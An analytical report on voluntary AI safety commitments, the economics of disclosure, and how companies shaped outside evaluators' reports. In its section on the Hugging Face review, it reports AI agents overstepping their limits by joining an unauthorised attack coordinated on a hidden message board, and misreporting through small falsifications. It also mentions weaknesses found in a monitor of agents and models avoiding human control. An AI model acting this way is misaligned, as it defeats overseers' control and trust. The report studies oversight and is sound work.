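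### Why members of the Frontier Model Forum scored higher

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. This is the closest thing to a comparison of members and non-members in AI, but factors other than the Forum could explain most of the gap.

Membership itself earned points, because one question asks whether a company belongs to a forum that shares information about risks. Removing that question and a related one about sharing information with other companies would shrink the gap between members and non-members only slightly, from about 34 percentage points to 30.

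Early signing is harder to separate from membership. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. But the July group was the six present or future members of the Forum plus Inflection, so comparing early signers with later ones is almost the same as comparing members with non-members. Inflection never joined the Forum and scored only 37%. Its low score hints that early signing was not enough by itself, but Inflection is a single company and much smaller than Google or Microsoft.

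The commitments also suited some companies better than others. Much of the text is about testing and protecting powerful models, which OpenAI and Anthropic develop as their main business. Several other signatories mostly build products on other developers' models. Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring future commitments to what each company does.

The Forum's admission test also favours companies that already publish a lot about safety. Who joins therefore probably makes members look better than non-members, whereas in the chemical industry it probably made them look worse.

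King and Lenox had three years of emissions data from before Responsible Care began. Wang and colleagues had no comparable scores from before July 2023, so their results cannot show that either the commitments or the Forum changed what any company did.

### Safety frameworks after Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and several more joined later. They promised to manage risks better, be more open and publish safety frameworks. By the time *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the results, 12 companies had published frameworks and six had not, including Mistral, Inflection and Zhipu.

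Stelling and colleagues scored each framework from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and responds to risks, and who is responsible. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider".

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The benchmark is deliberately high, since airlines and nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods. It may be fairer to compare each company with what other AI companies already promise. A framework that combined the best provision on each criterion from the twelve frameworks would score 54%, three times the median.

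Nine of the twelve companies scored zero for committing to look for kinds of risk that nobody had yet identified. All twelve scored below 25% for defining their acceptable level of risk in terms an outsider could check, and none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

Eight companies appear in both studies:

| Company | Forum member | White House commitments | Safety framework |
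|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | Yes | 80% | 34% |
| Google | Yes | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | Yes | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | No | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | No | 43% | 8% |

Across the twelve frameworks, Forum members averaged 24% and the other six companies 14%. Anthropic and OpenAI account for most of this lead. The other four members scored between 18% and 21%, and G42, an Emirati company outside the Forum, beat all four with 24%. Stelling and colleagues did the study at SaferAI, and they disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. The Forum published several reports on how to write and apply these frameworks, but most of its members' frameworks scored only slightly higher than those of xAI and Nvidia, which got 16%.

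The scores rate documents, which can be a poor guide to conduct. OpenAI got only 10% for sharing information with other companies and governments because its framework does not specify what it would share. Yet OpenAI had signed the Forum's information-sharing agreement, which its framework does not mention. Conversely, xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the usual testing report. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underrate a careful company that writes little and overrate a careless one that writes well.

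### Promises that became weaker

Two companies, including xAI, revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were conducting their study. In February 2025 xAI promised that outside experts would test its safeguards. Its August framework says only that it "may" give outside experts unredacted copies of its publications. xAI had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately, but the August version says only that it may do so.

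Google DeepMind made its framework less precise. One danger threshold had covered AI that substantially speeds up AI research, for example by doubling the rate of progress from 2020 to 2024. The new version compares the speed-up with "historical rates" and gives no number. It also lets the company justify releasing a model by arguing that the model adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose. If every developer reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them.

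Neither company clearly justified these changes. Google belongs to the Forum and xAI does not, so membership evidently does not prevent a company from weakening its promises. Stelling and colleagues caution that a company may simplify its public policy while keeping or even strengthening its internal rules. Outsiders cannot tell whether this has happened.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, found the same tendency more widely. Its AI Safety Index grades developers on their safety practices as well as their written frameworks. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that no company got more than a C+ in the latest edition, from July 2026. The evaluators accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier commitments. All four belong to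 the Forum, directly or through a parent company. This does not make the Forum responsible, since these companies may have had more commitments to weaken in the first place.

Anthropic's policy is the clearest example. Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptably low, whatever its competitors were doing. In February 2026 it issued a third version of the policy, which dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Anthropic's top framework score of 34% applies to the earlier version.

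Unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic published a long explanation of why it thought the change was right, which Stelling and colleagues give as an example of how to revise a framework openly. The general argument against promising to pause alone resembles the free-rider problem. The company that stops bears the whole loss while its rivals carry on, so the danger hardly falls, and it might even grow if the rivals are less careful. The counterargument is that a promise to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the company, and a company that can withdraw the promise as that moment approaches has not really bound itself.

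The Frontier Model Forum's published rules did not prevent Anthropic from acting as it did, because they require a company to keep a review process but not to promise that it will ever pause.

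## What decides what goes into a forum's public report?

A voluntary forum can publish only what its members let it publish. When informed people disagree about how serious a risk is, or whether it exists, each member has commercial and legal reasons to prefer a vaguer report. The members also have to agree on a common text, so the report can be very bland even if nobody has lied or tried to hide anything.

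### Why silence should give a company away

Economic theory suggests at first that a company cannot gain by keeping quiet. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds up to 100 apples, but only the seller knows how many are inside, and the seller may stay silent but not lie. A seller with three apples could truthfully promise "at least three", so buyers who hear nothing conclude that the box is empty. Buyers who hear "at least six" conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. The seller therefore does best to reveal the exact number.

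Suppose that tests give six AI developers safety scores of 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, and each developer wants the public to believe its score is as high as possible. If none publishes, the public can only assume that each has the average score, 35, so the developers with 40, 50 and 60 publish. The remaining three average 20, so the developer with 30 publishes too, and then the one with 20. The public can work out that the last silent developer has the lowest score, so that developer gains nothing by staying silent. Economists call this process unravelling, and where it happens, a law requiring publication would change very little.

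Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about a salesman and a buyer, but stated that it holds only if communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect that the salesman is holding something back. In a variation, the buyer can take in only some of the data, and the salesman presents the most favourable results. A reader who knows that a developer ran 50 similar tests and published 10 should therefore assume that the other 40 went no better than the worst of the 10. But readers of a forum's report seldom know how many tests the members ran.

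### When silence pays

Publishing usually has some downside for a company. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) builds on a 1983 model by the economist Robert Verrecchia, in which a company loses something whenever it discloses information, perhaps because competitors or regulators can use it. Suppose a developer loses the equivalent of 12 points by publishing. The developers with 40, 50 and 60 still publish. The one with 30 would end up with 18, less than the 20 the public assumes for a silent developer, so it stays silent along with the two below it.

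Bertomeu and colleagues show that companies may still disclose everything despite such a loss if very bad outcomes are common enough, because the public then thinks very badly of a silent company. If the worst developer in the example scored −100 instead of 10, the other five would all accept the 12-point loss to avoid being mistaken for it. The worst outcomes from AI could be catastrophic, but this pushes developers to disclose only if the public believes that a silent developer might be hiding something that bad, and many people do not believe it when the risk is contested.

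Outsiders may also not know what information a company has. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect future earnings. One answer is that a silent manager may have nothing to report and no way to prove it. If publishing is free again and the example includes six more developers that have not run the tests, whose scores would also average 35, the developers with scores of 10 and 20 can stay silent too. The eight silent developers would then average 30. Both low scorers gain from silence because the public cannot tell them from developers that never tested.

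There is no agreed test for many contested AI risks, such as whether a model would deceive its developer in an untested situation. A developer that publishes nothing about this may have found something worrying or may never have tested for it. It may prefer not to test, because without a test it has no bad result to explain.

Readers must also be able to judge what a company tells them. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who has contributed to the study of ulcers. A listener might need four years of medical training to understand the contribution, while "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" is too vague to verify. A developer reporting the results of a biological safety test has a similar problem. A score of 40% means little to readers who don't know how experts score or how hard the developer tried to get good answers out of the model, and "we found no significant uplift" leaves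 out what would count as significant.

Even when information is simple, people are less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), some participants in an experiment decided whether to reveal a piece of information, and others guessed what it was. The first group revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many in the second were not suspicious enough unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of AI safety reports get very little feedback, since they may not learn for years whether a silent company was hiding a real danger, and for some risks they may never find out.

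When a risk is contested, readers disagree about what counts as good news. If a developer reports that its model sometimes tries to avoid human control, one reader may praise its honesty, another may demand a ban, and a third may dismiss the report as an advertisement for the model's power. Bond and Zeng (2018) argue in *Silence is Safest* that uncertainty about an audience's preferences is itself a reason not to disclose. A cautious manager may therefore leave the finding out without knowing whether it would have helped or hurt the company.

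### What lawyers take out

Publishing a safety finding can increase a company's legal liability. If a company reports that its model can help people attack computer networks, and someone later uses it for that, the victim's lawyers can use the report to show that the company knew. Keeping the finding unpublished makes a lawsuit less likely, but it gives only partial protection because a court can order the company to hand over internal documents. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) raised the concern that without protection from liability, companies may suppress information that would raise awareness of a risk. *AI Security Priorities* recommends research into legal safe harbours for companies that share information in good faith. These would need to protect companies for reporting a danger without excusing the carelessness that caused it.

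Securities law can both discourage and encourage disclosure. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that investors cannot sue over pure silence under the antifraud rule on misleading statements, although they can sue over half-truths. A company that publishes a detailed but incomplete account of a danger may therefore be more exposed to lawsuits than one that publishes nothing, unless another rule requires it to disclose. A general warning that AI may cause harm is safer than either because it is hard to call false. But a company that has boasted about its safety may need to publish a bad result quickly so that its earlier statements do not mislead investors.

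Competition law is a particular problem for joint reports, because a joint recommendation can look like an agreement among rivals. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that American courts generally condemn outright any agreement to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, and judge most others by weighing benefits against harms. Felstead thinks joint testing and the sharing of incident reports would probably pass. A contract requiring every developer to pause when one developer's model failed a danger test would carry considerable risk, since pausing restricts output. A company faces little risk if it decides alone to pause, and none if a law requires it to.

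A forum's lawyers would therefore have few worries about a sentence describing how members test their models, but might well strike out one recommending that all members delay a model that fails. This could be part of why the Frontier Model Forum's technical reports describe current practice and set so few requirements. But the reports would read the same if members simply did not want to bind themselves.

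Uncertainty about competition law makes lawyers more cautious than the law may require. American competition authorities withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, partly because the guidelines did not address technologies such as AI, according to the American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*. The Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment on Guidance* (2026) records that the authorities opened an inquiry into new guidance in February 2026 and took comments until 21 May. The International Center for Law & Economics points to a joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 that covered only publicly released models, and cites the suggestion that competition law may discourage such work on unreleased ones. Outsiders know least about unreleased models, and a warning about one could still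 affect its release.

Companies may also redact reports to protect trade secrets or withhold dangerous details. An account of how a developer discovered a dangerous ability may reveal how it trained the model, and a full description of a jailbreak would let readers repeat it. Participants at the workshop on risk modelling favoured tiered disclosure, in which everyone would get the general findings and trusted technical bodies would also see the detailed scenarios and numbers. They also suggested that the structure of a risk model, meaning how one event could lead to another, is often more useful to outsiders and less sensitive than its exact figures.

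Many of these reasons are sound, but outsiders cannot see which one applies to a missing passage. In Bertomeu and colleagues' model, each company knows its own cost of disclosure and the public can only guess at it, so a developer hiding an embarrassing result can look like one protecting a real secret. Companies in the model may still publish bad news. The managers' profit forecasts that the researchers studied include many negative surprises, which make sense if disclosure costs some companies little. A forum could let an independent reviewer read each redacted passage and check the stated reason.

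### Twelve findings and six members

So far each company has decided for itself what to publish. A forum's report also has to get past the other members.

If one objection is enough to remove a finding from a forum's report, members who each object to only a few findings can together remove most of them. Suppose a forum's staff send six members a draft with 12 contested findings, and each member objects to any given finding with probability 0.2, independently of the others. Each member would object to only two or three findings on average, and could honestly claim to have edited the draft lightly. But the probability that all six accept a given finding is 0.8^6, or about 0.26, so only about three of the 12 would remain.

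If removing a finding takes four objections, each finding has a probability of about 0.98 of staying in the report, so nearly all 12 remain. The difference comes entirely from the rule, since the members are just as sensitive as before.

Members of the same industry probably object to many of the same things. If all six members have identical objections, each finding stays in the report with probability 0.8 under either rule, so about 9.6 of the 12 remain. A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose that three findings threaten the whole industry, and each member objects to each of them with probability 0.65. The other nine are mild, and the probability for each is 0.05. The average probability of an objection is still 0.2.

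| Objections needed to remove a finding | Independent objections | Three findings that most members dislike | Identical objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.1 remain | 6.6 remain | 9.6 remain |
| Two | 7.9 remain | 8.8 remain | 9.6 remain |
| Four | 11.8 remain | 10.1 remain | 9.6 remain |

When one objection is enough to block a finding, correlation makes the report longer but not necessarily more useful. In the middle column, almost all of the 6.6 surviving findings are mild, and the chance that any of the three serious findings survives is about 1 in 180. Requiring four objections would keep about one of the three in the report. That is a large improvement, but it still leaves out most of what the public would want to know.

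Members' objections can also overlap very little. Suppose two of the 12 findings embarrass each member, and each member objects only to its own two. If a single objection is enough to remove a finding, the whole report is lost. All 12 findings would stay if removal took four objections, because none would attract that many.

The example treats a finding as either kept or removed, but members can also bargain over wording. A company that dislikes "models can evade monitoring" might accept "monitoring may face challenges in some settings", and the report would then include the finding but leave out much of its content. Experienced staff may also stop proposing findings they expect someone to block, in which case counting objections would make the members look more tolerant than they are.

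Vetoes also interfere with unravelling. *Disclosure and Incentives in Teams* (Onuchic and Ramos, 2023) models a team deciding whether to reveal a joint result that affects its members' reputations. If any member can reveal the result alone, outsiders who hear nothing conclude that it was bad for everyone, so the team always reveals it. If each member has a veto, outsiders cannot tell whom the result would have embarrassed, so silence harms each member less and the team can hide some results.

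Full disclosure is still possible when members have vetoes, but only if the public is extremely suspicious of silence. Onuchic and Ramos find such suspicion reasonable only if publishing requires no more agreement than concealing. In a forum of six members, this means that publishing a finding can require at most three votes, so removing it takes at least four objections. The team in their model reveals all of its result or none, whereas a forum can cut a report sentence by sentence and so can probably hide more.

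The same model contains an argument for vetoes. If a weaker member can block publication, a member with good results has a reason to help the weaker one improve. This could benefit a safety forum, but only if members can improve each other's results, for example by sharing safeguards. When a company's efforts improve only its own results, letting every member publish alone gives stronger incentives.

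### Drafting rules that keep findings in

A forum could adopt a rule of named dissents, under which members can object to a finding but not remove it. Any member that disagrees adds its name and reasons to the report. In the example, the report would include all 12 findings and about 14 dissents. Readers would see which companies objected to each finding, and a weak objection might embarrass a company more than the finding did. However, the rule would not keep dangerous details out of the report, because members could not remove them by objecting.

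Minority reports leave the main text to the majority but let any member publish what the others rejected. The physicist Richard Feynman added a personal appendix to the official report on the Challenger space shuttle disaster of 1986. He contrasted working engineers' estimates that roughly 1 flight in 100 would fail with managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. In the drafting example, a finding would go unpublished only if all six members objected to it, which has a probability of 1 in 15,625. That assumes a member will publish whatever it does not object to. Unlike Feynman, a company has a business to protect. It might decide that a finding is not worth a quarrel with five competitors, and a confidentiality agreement could forbid it to publish.

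A forum could remove its members' vetoes by having independent authors write the report and letting companies correct errors and request redactions but not approve the conclusions. The authors' independence depends on who appoints them and whether the forum can dismiss them, as the chemical industry did with its Public Advisory Panel. It also depends on access to data, which companies can refuse to supply. If each company independently refuses with probability 0.2, a finding that relies on one company's data can be published with probability 0.8, but one that compares all six can be published with probability of only 0.26, the same as under a veto. Outside authors therefore need a promise of access as well as control of the text, especially for the comparisons that readers would find most useful.

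Under publication by default, a report becomes public on a fixed date unless members agree to withhold something for a reason the forum defined in advance. This prevents a member from blocking a finding by delaying its reply. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software, is a partial model. It generally gives a manufacturer 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. An AI forum might need to allow longer for a weakness that developers don't know how to repair.

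Publishing findings by default seems the best starting point, provided that it takes four objections to remove one and the report lists how many findings members withheld and why. Even a short list, such as "two findings withheld for security, one as a trade secret", would let readers know that something is missing, which is the condition Milgrom identified. Members who disagree about evidence could publish named dissents, and an independent reader could check the redactions. A forum could adopt these rules without any power to fine or expel members. But the members would have to vote for them, and a member has less reason to do so the more it has to hide.

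### The case for confidentiality

The strongest reply to critics of secretive forums is that people tend to speak more freely when what they say cannot be used to punish them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes this case in its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (12 May 2026). The Forum argues that information sharing depends heavily on trust and quickly loses its value if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or giving competitors an advantage. Its own agreement therefore lets recipients use what they learn only for safety and security purposes, such as testing models or improving safeguards.

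The Forum wants to keep this exchange separate from incident reporting. It recommends that taking part in an exchange not trigger a duty to report, and that voluntary channels generally handle near misses and early warning signs. It also asks for precise definitions of a reportable incident, written with input from the companies that must report, and for deadlines that leave time for proper analysis.

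Precise definitions would help, since a flood of trivial reports could bury a serious one. A law can require a company to report a harmful event whether or not the company has told other members about it. Under such a law, sharing adds little legal risk, so the worry about triggering a duty to report is weaker than it looks. The Forum's brief compares sharing, reporting and response in some detail but does not discuss what the public should learn. If near misses are shared only privately, outsiders may hear of a danger only after it has caused harm.

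The brief says aviation and nuclear energy offer useful lessons but gives no evidence from either, though aviation does provide some. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake about six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

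The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting confidential reports of such incidents. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no such power, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System removes names and other identifying details. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days, but the protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have since sent in well over a million reports.

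That volume is good evidence that confidentiality makes people more candid, although some surely report mainly to avoid a penalty. It is much weaker evidence that the system prevents crashes, since aircraft, navigation and training all improved over the same decades. The reports also cannot show how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary.

NASA, an independent body, runs aviation's confidential reporting system. It issues safety alerts and keeps a public database of reports with identifying details removed, so a pilot at any airline, or a journalist, can read what went wrong without learning who made the mistake. Airlines must still report accidents to the authorities. The Frontier Model Forum's members govern the Forum themselves, and its exchange keeps both the company and the content private. Aviation's experience therefore supports confidential reporting, but not keeping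 the lessons secret.

NASA's system would be harder to copy with only six companies. Thousands of pilots could have made the same mistake, but an account of a failure in a frontier model might identify its developer even without a name. The forum could delay publication, combine several incidents or leave out technical details. It could also accept reports from individual employees, as NASA does, through an outside body that removed their names. An engineer at a large developer would be much easier to keep anonymous than the developer, but the developer would have to promise not to punish staff who reported.

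## What evidence is there that safety reports have been softened?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed a few days later that they should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that in early October both companies were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared the findings might reveal trade secrets.

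A company that controls a report's text can soften it by making a risk or failing appear smaller, vaguer or less certain than the authors first wrote. The best evidence is a record of the change, such as an earlier draft or an admission by the authors. A contract that lets a company edit a report shows only that the company could have softened it. When authors acknowledge a redaction, readers know that something is missing but not whether it was alarming. The weakest evidence is a gap that outsiders notice, because the authors may never have had the missing facts.

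### The talks of October 2026

Both of Reuters' sources said Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict editorial control as late as 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved past that position, although only one source described this.

Anthropic replied that the account did not fit all of its discussions. It told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, criteria and conclusions and decide what to publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while those evaluators learn how its models operate. OpenAI denied wanting approval over the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice is to redact confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

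Anthropic's answer is narrower than Amodei's promise because a newcomer would need the company's approval to publish. Anthropic has chosen Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but in September they had not yet agreed on what Faculty could see or how it would report its findings.

Reuters also saw a type of contract that AI companies already use with some evaluators, which can bar them from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies routinely include such terms, and their effect depends on what counts as confidential. If that includes everything not already public, the company can block publication of almost anything an evaluator learned inside the company, without claiming a right to edit the report.

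The fear of leaks is reasonable, because embedded evaluators may see unreleased models and later work for a competitor. The parties were discussing whether company employees should watch embedded teams, and whether to stop evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Neither measure changes the report's wording, but staff may speak less frankly in front of a colleague, and an evaluator who works inside only one company cannot compare it with another.

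The companies could redact secrets and correct errors without a veto, so it is hard to see why they would need to approve the whole report. However, the claim that they wanted strict control comes from unnamed people, and nobody has shown that either company used a right of approval to weaken a finding.

Evaluators had set out their own minimum conditions in a September open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for independent control of their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. The letter is good evidence of what evaluators fear, but it does not show that a company altered any particular report.

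The fear of retaliation is understandable because the companies choose their evaluators and can choose someone else next time. Conrad Stosz, who once led the US government's AI testing centre and now works for the evaluator Transluce, noted in Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) that the companies planned to set the terms of their audits themselves and were not asking for more oversight by that centre. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the resulting balance of power as lopsided.

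Employees who talk to evaluators may also feel at risk. OpenAI dismissed three people in autumn 2026, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, and two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Whichever account is right, staff who hear both may become more careful about what they tell evaluators, and anything they withhold could be missing from the evaluators' reports.

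### Edits to the Hugging Face review

The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 had been taking hacking tests at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

OpenAI invited two non-profits to study the agents' behaviour: Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), which tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on the risk of losing control of AI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), is the best-documented case of a company influencing an outside review of its AI, largely because the reviewers described the process themselves.

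OpenAI could redact any non-public information. In return, the reviewers could describe the scope and terms of their work and state whether OpenAI had removed anything important without explaining the removal in the text. They reported that it had not.

The reviewers' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, so the reviewers paraphrased others in curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some figures and part of one agent's name.

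Trade secrecy is a plausible reason for these cuts, because the original wording of the reasoning, which OpenAI normally keeps from its customers, might help a competitor work out how it trains its models. But some passages presumably give away more than others, so a fixed limit of 30 looks more like a compromise than a judgement about each passage. The curly brackets at least show readers where the original wording is missing.

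The other edits are harder to attribute to secrecy. After feedback from OpenAI, the reviewers made corrections and changed the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". Accuracy would explain the corrections, and clearer writing helps every reader, but neither secrecy nor accuracy obviously requires a different tone. The reviewers did not list the changes, so outsiders know the report was edited but not whether the edits made the incident look less serious. The reviewers wrote at least two earlier versions, so someone with access to those drafts could find out.

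METR's work depends on good relations with companies, and the reviewers knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. They disclosed in a footnote that this also affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting, but said they stood by their substantive conclusions.

METR took no payment from OpenAI, although it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. The pressure to soften the report came mainly from METR's need for future access. The motive may have been public-spirited, since slightly softening one report could be worthwhile if it made several more investigations possible. Even so, readers who don't know what METR toned down will underestimate the problem.

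However, the published report is not especially gentle. It describes hundreds of agents joining an attack they recognised as outside their assigned tasks. About 7% of the transcripts the reviewers studied contained small falsifications by the agents. The reviewers also recorded the gaps in what OpenAI first gave them. They had planned a two-day visit and received about 285 transcripts. After they pointed out what was missing, OpenAI invited them back twice and expanded the collection to about 1,300, which a company determined to hide what happened would be unlikely to do.

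METR also continued to criticise OpenAI. On 22 October METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood had found several new vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents.

OpenAI may have had more influence through its choice of what the reviewers could examine. It set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. OpenAI asked for one of these, on whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the agents' misbehaviour. The question was sensible because many of the agents had unintentionally been given impossible tasks, but the answer could also make the behaviour look less alarming.

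The agreement did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation, its planned repairs, or whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern. OpenAI had already disclosed that agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and that they continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July, but the reviewers did not check its account of these events.

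OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day as the reviewers' 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The reviewers had not seen OpenAI's report in advance. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* accurately describes their work as an assessment of model behaviour, but a hurried reader could easily assume that they had approved OpenAI's whole account.

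Strictly speaking, a narrow scope does not soften a report, because nobody changes what the authors wrote. To judge whether OpenAI chose the limits for convenience or to avoid embarrassment, a reader would need to know which questions the reviewers requested and which OpenAI refused. The final list omits three subjects that METR had recommended for such investigations in July. One is how the behaviour arose during training, which would be hard to establish in six days but also awkward for the developer.

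### The evidence that Anthropic removed

On 5 November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. After 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3.

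Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it used this right far more heavily than OpenAI had. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. In a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR wrote that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic removed the detailed list of the data METR had seen, leaving only a summary. According to Mowshowitz, it also removed the analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might stop progress from accelerating further. In a few cases, Anthropic had not shown METR the relevant information because it considered that information too sensitive.

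Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

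This explanation is more convincing than the one for the Hugging Face edits. METR had seen how efficiently Anthropic trains its models, how it divides its computing power and what its unreleased models can do. Competitors would find this valuable, and Anthropic had asked the whole industry to slow down, so it had some reason not to help them accelerate. Anthropic also let METR publish the central estimate, which a company trying to hide the acceleration would surely have removed.

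Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and its financial interests could have influenced the redactions in either direction. Investors might welcome news of rapid progress, but they might also worry about an AI that improved faster than anyone could control it. Those interests therefore don't settle whether the report was softened.

Whatever the motive, the redactions made the finding less certain for readers because they limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration. METR conceded that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence, so an expert who saw the missing pages might reach a different conclusion, and the acceleration could be faster or slower than METR thinks. A sceptic can also dismiss the estimate as the opinion of a few people who saw secret data.

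METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted the report and whether its findings depended on the missing material. A German translation of METR's summary, in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, also mentions a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Such a table shows readers roughly what is missing, but they cannot judge whether the missing evidence supports METR's estimate. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the whole report.

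### Did Anthropic understate the speed-up?

METR also reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in August. After reading a private version and other internal data, it concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. This expert judgement is better evidence than an outsider's guess, but METR inferred the understatement and did not document an edit that softened the report.

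According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the August report that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. METR's estimate that progress had doubled covers every cause of the speed-up, and METR attributes roughly 80% of the increase to AI. Doubling is a 100% increase, so AI alone would make progress about 1.8 times as fast. METR's figure is also for October, not August. Anthropic's sentence could therefore have been correct even if the report as a whole left the wrong impression.

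Anthropic may simply have been slow to recognise what was happening. Its published estimates rose during the autumn, from at least 1.5 times in the documentation for Opus 5.5 to 1.7 times for Haiku 5.5. METR's calculation, which included newer unreleased models, gave 1.9. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected much acceleration. If outsiders with no product to defend also guessed too low, it is quite plausible that Anthropic made an honest mistake.

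The private version of the August report could help settle the matter. If it contains a higher estimate than the public version, someone lowered the figure or left it out, and Anthropic would need to explain why. If both versions give the same estimate, the authors probably misjudged the speed-up. METR has read both and could tell the public how they differ if Anthropic allowed it to.

In May, METR (2026) had already judged that the February 2026 edition did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because Anthropic cited a staff survey that was too small and too badly framed to be much use as evidence. A weak argument can make a danger look smaller even if nobody softened the draft. Anthropic gave METR access to its data again three months after the review, which is evidence that METR can publish a harsh verdict on a company and still get access.

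### Telling a secret from an embarrassment

When readers asked about METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato replied that its redactions covered some details of a checklist, longer extracts from the model's reasoning and background on an interim report, and that none had affected METR's conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* opens with a similar assurance for the four companies it covers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

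These statements are useful, but they come from authors who had agreed to the redactions. In 2025 METR, acting as an independent reader, read Anthropic's report on the risk of its models sabotaging work, both with and without the redactions, and found the redactions justified on balance. METR had not written the report, so it was not defending redactions it had agreed to as an author, but it still needed Anthropic's cooperation for future work.

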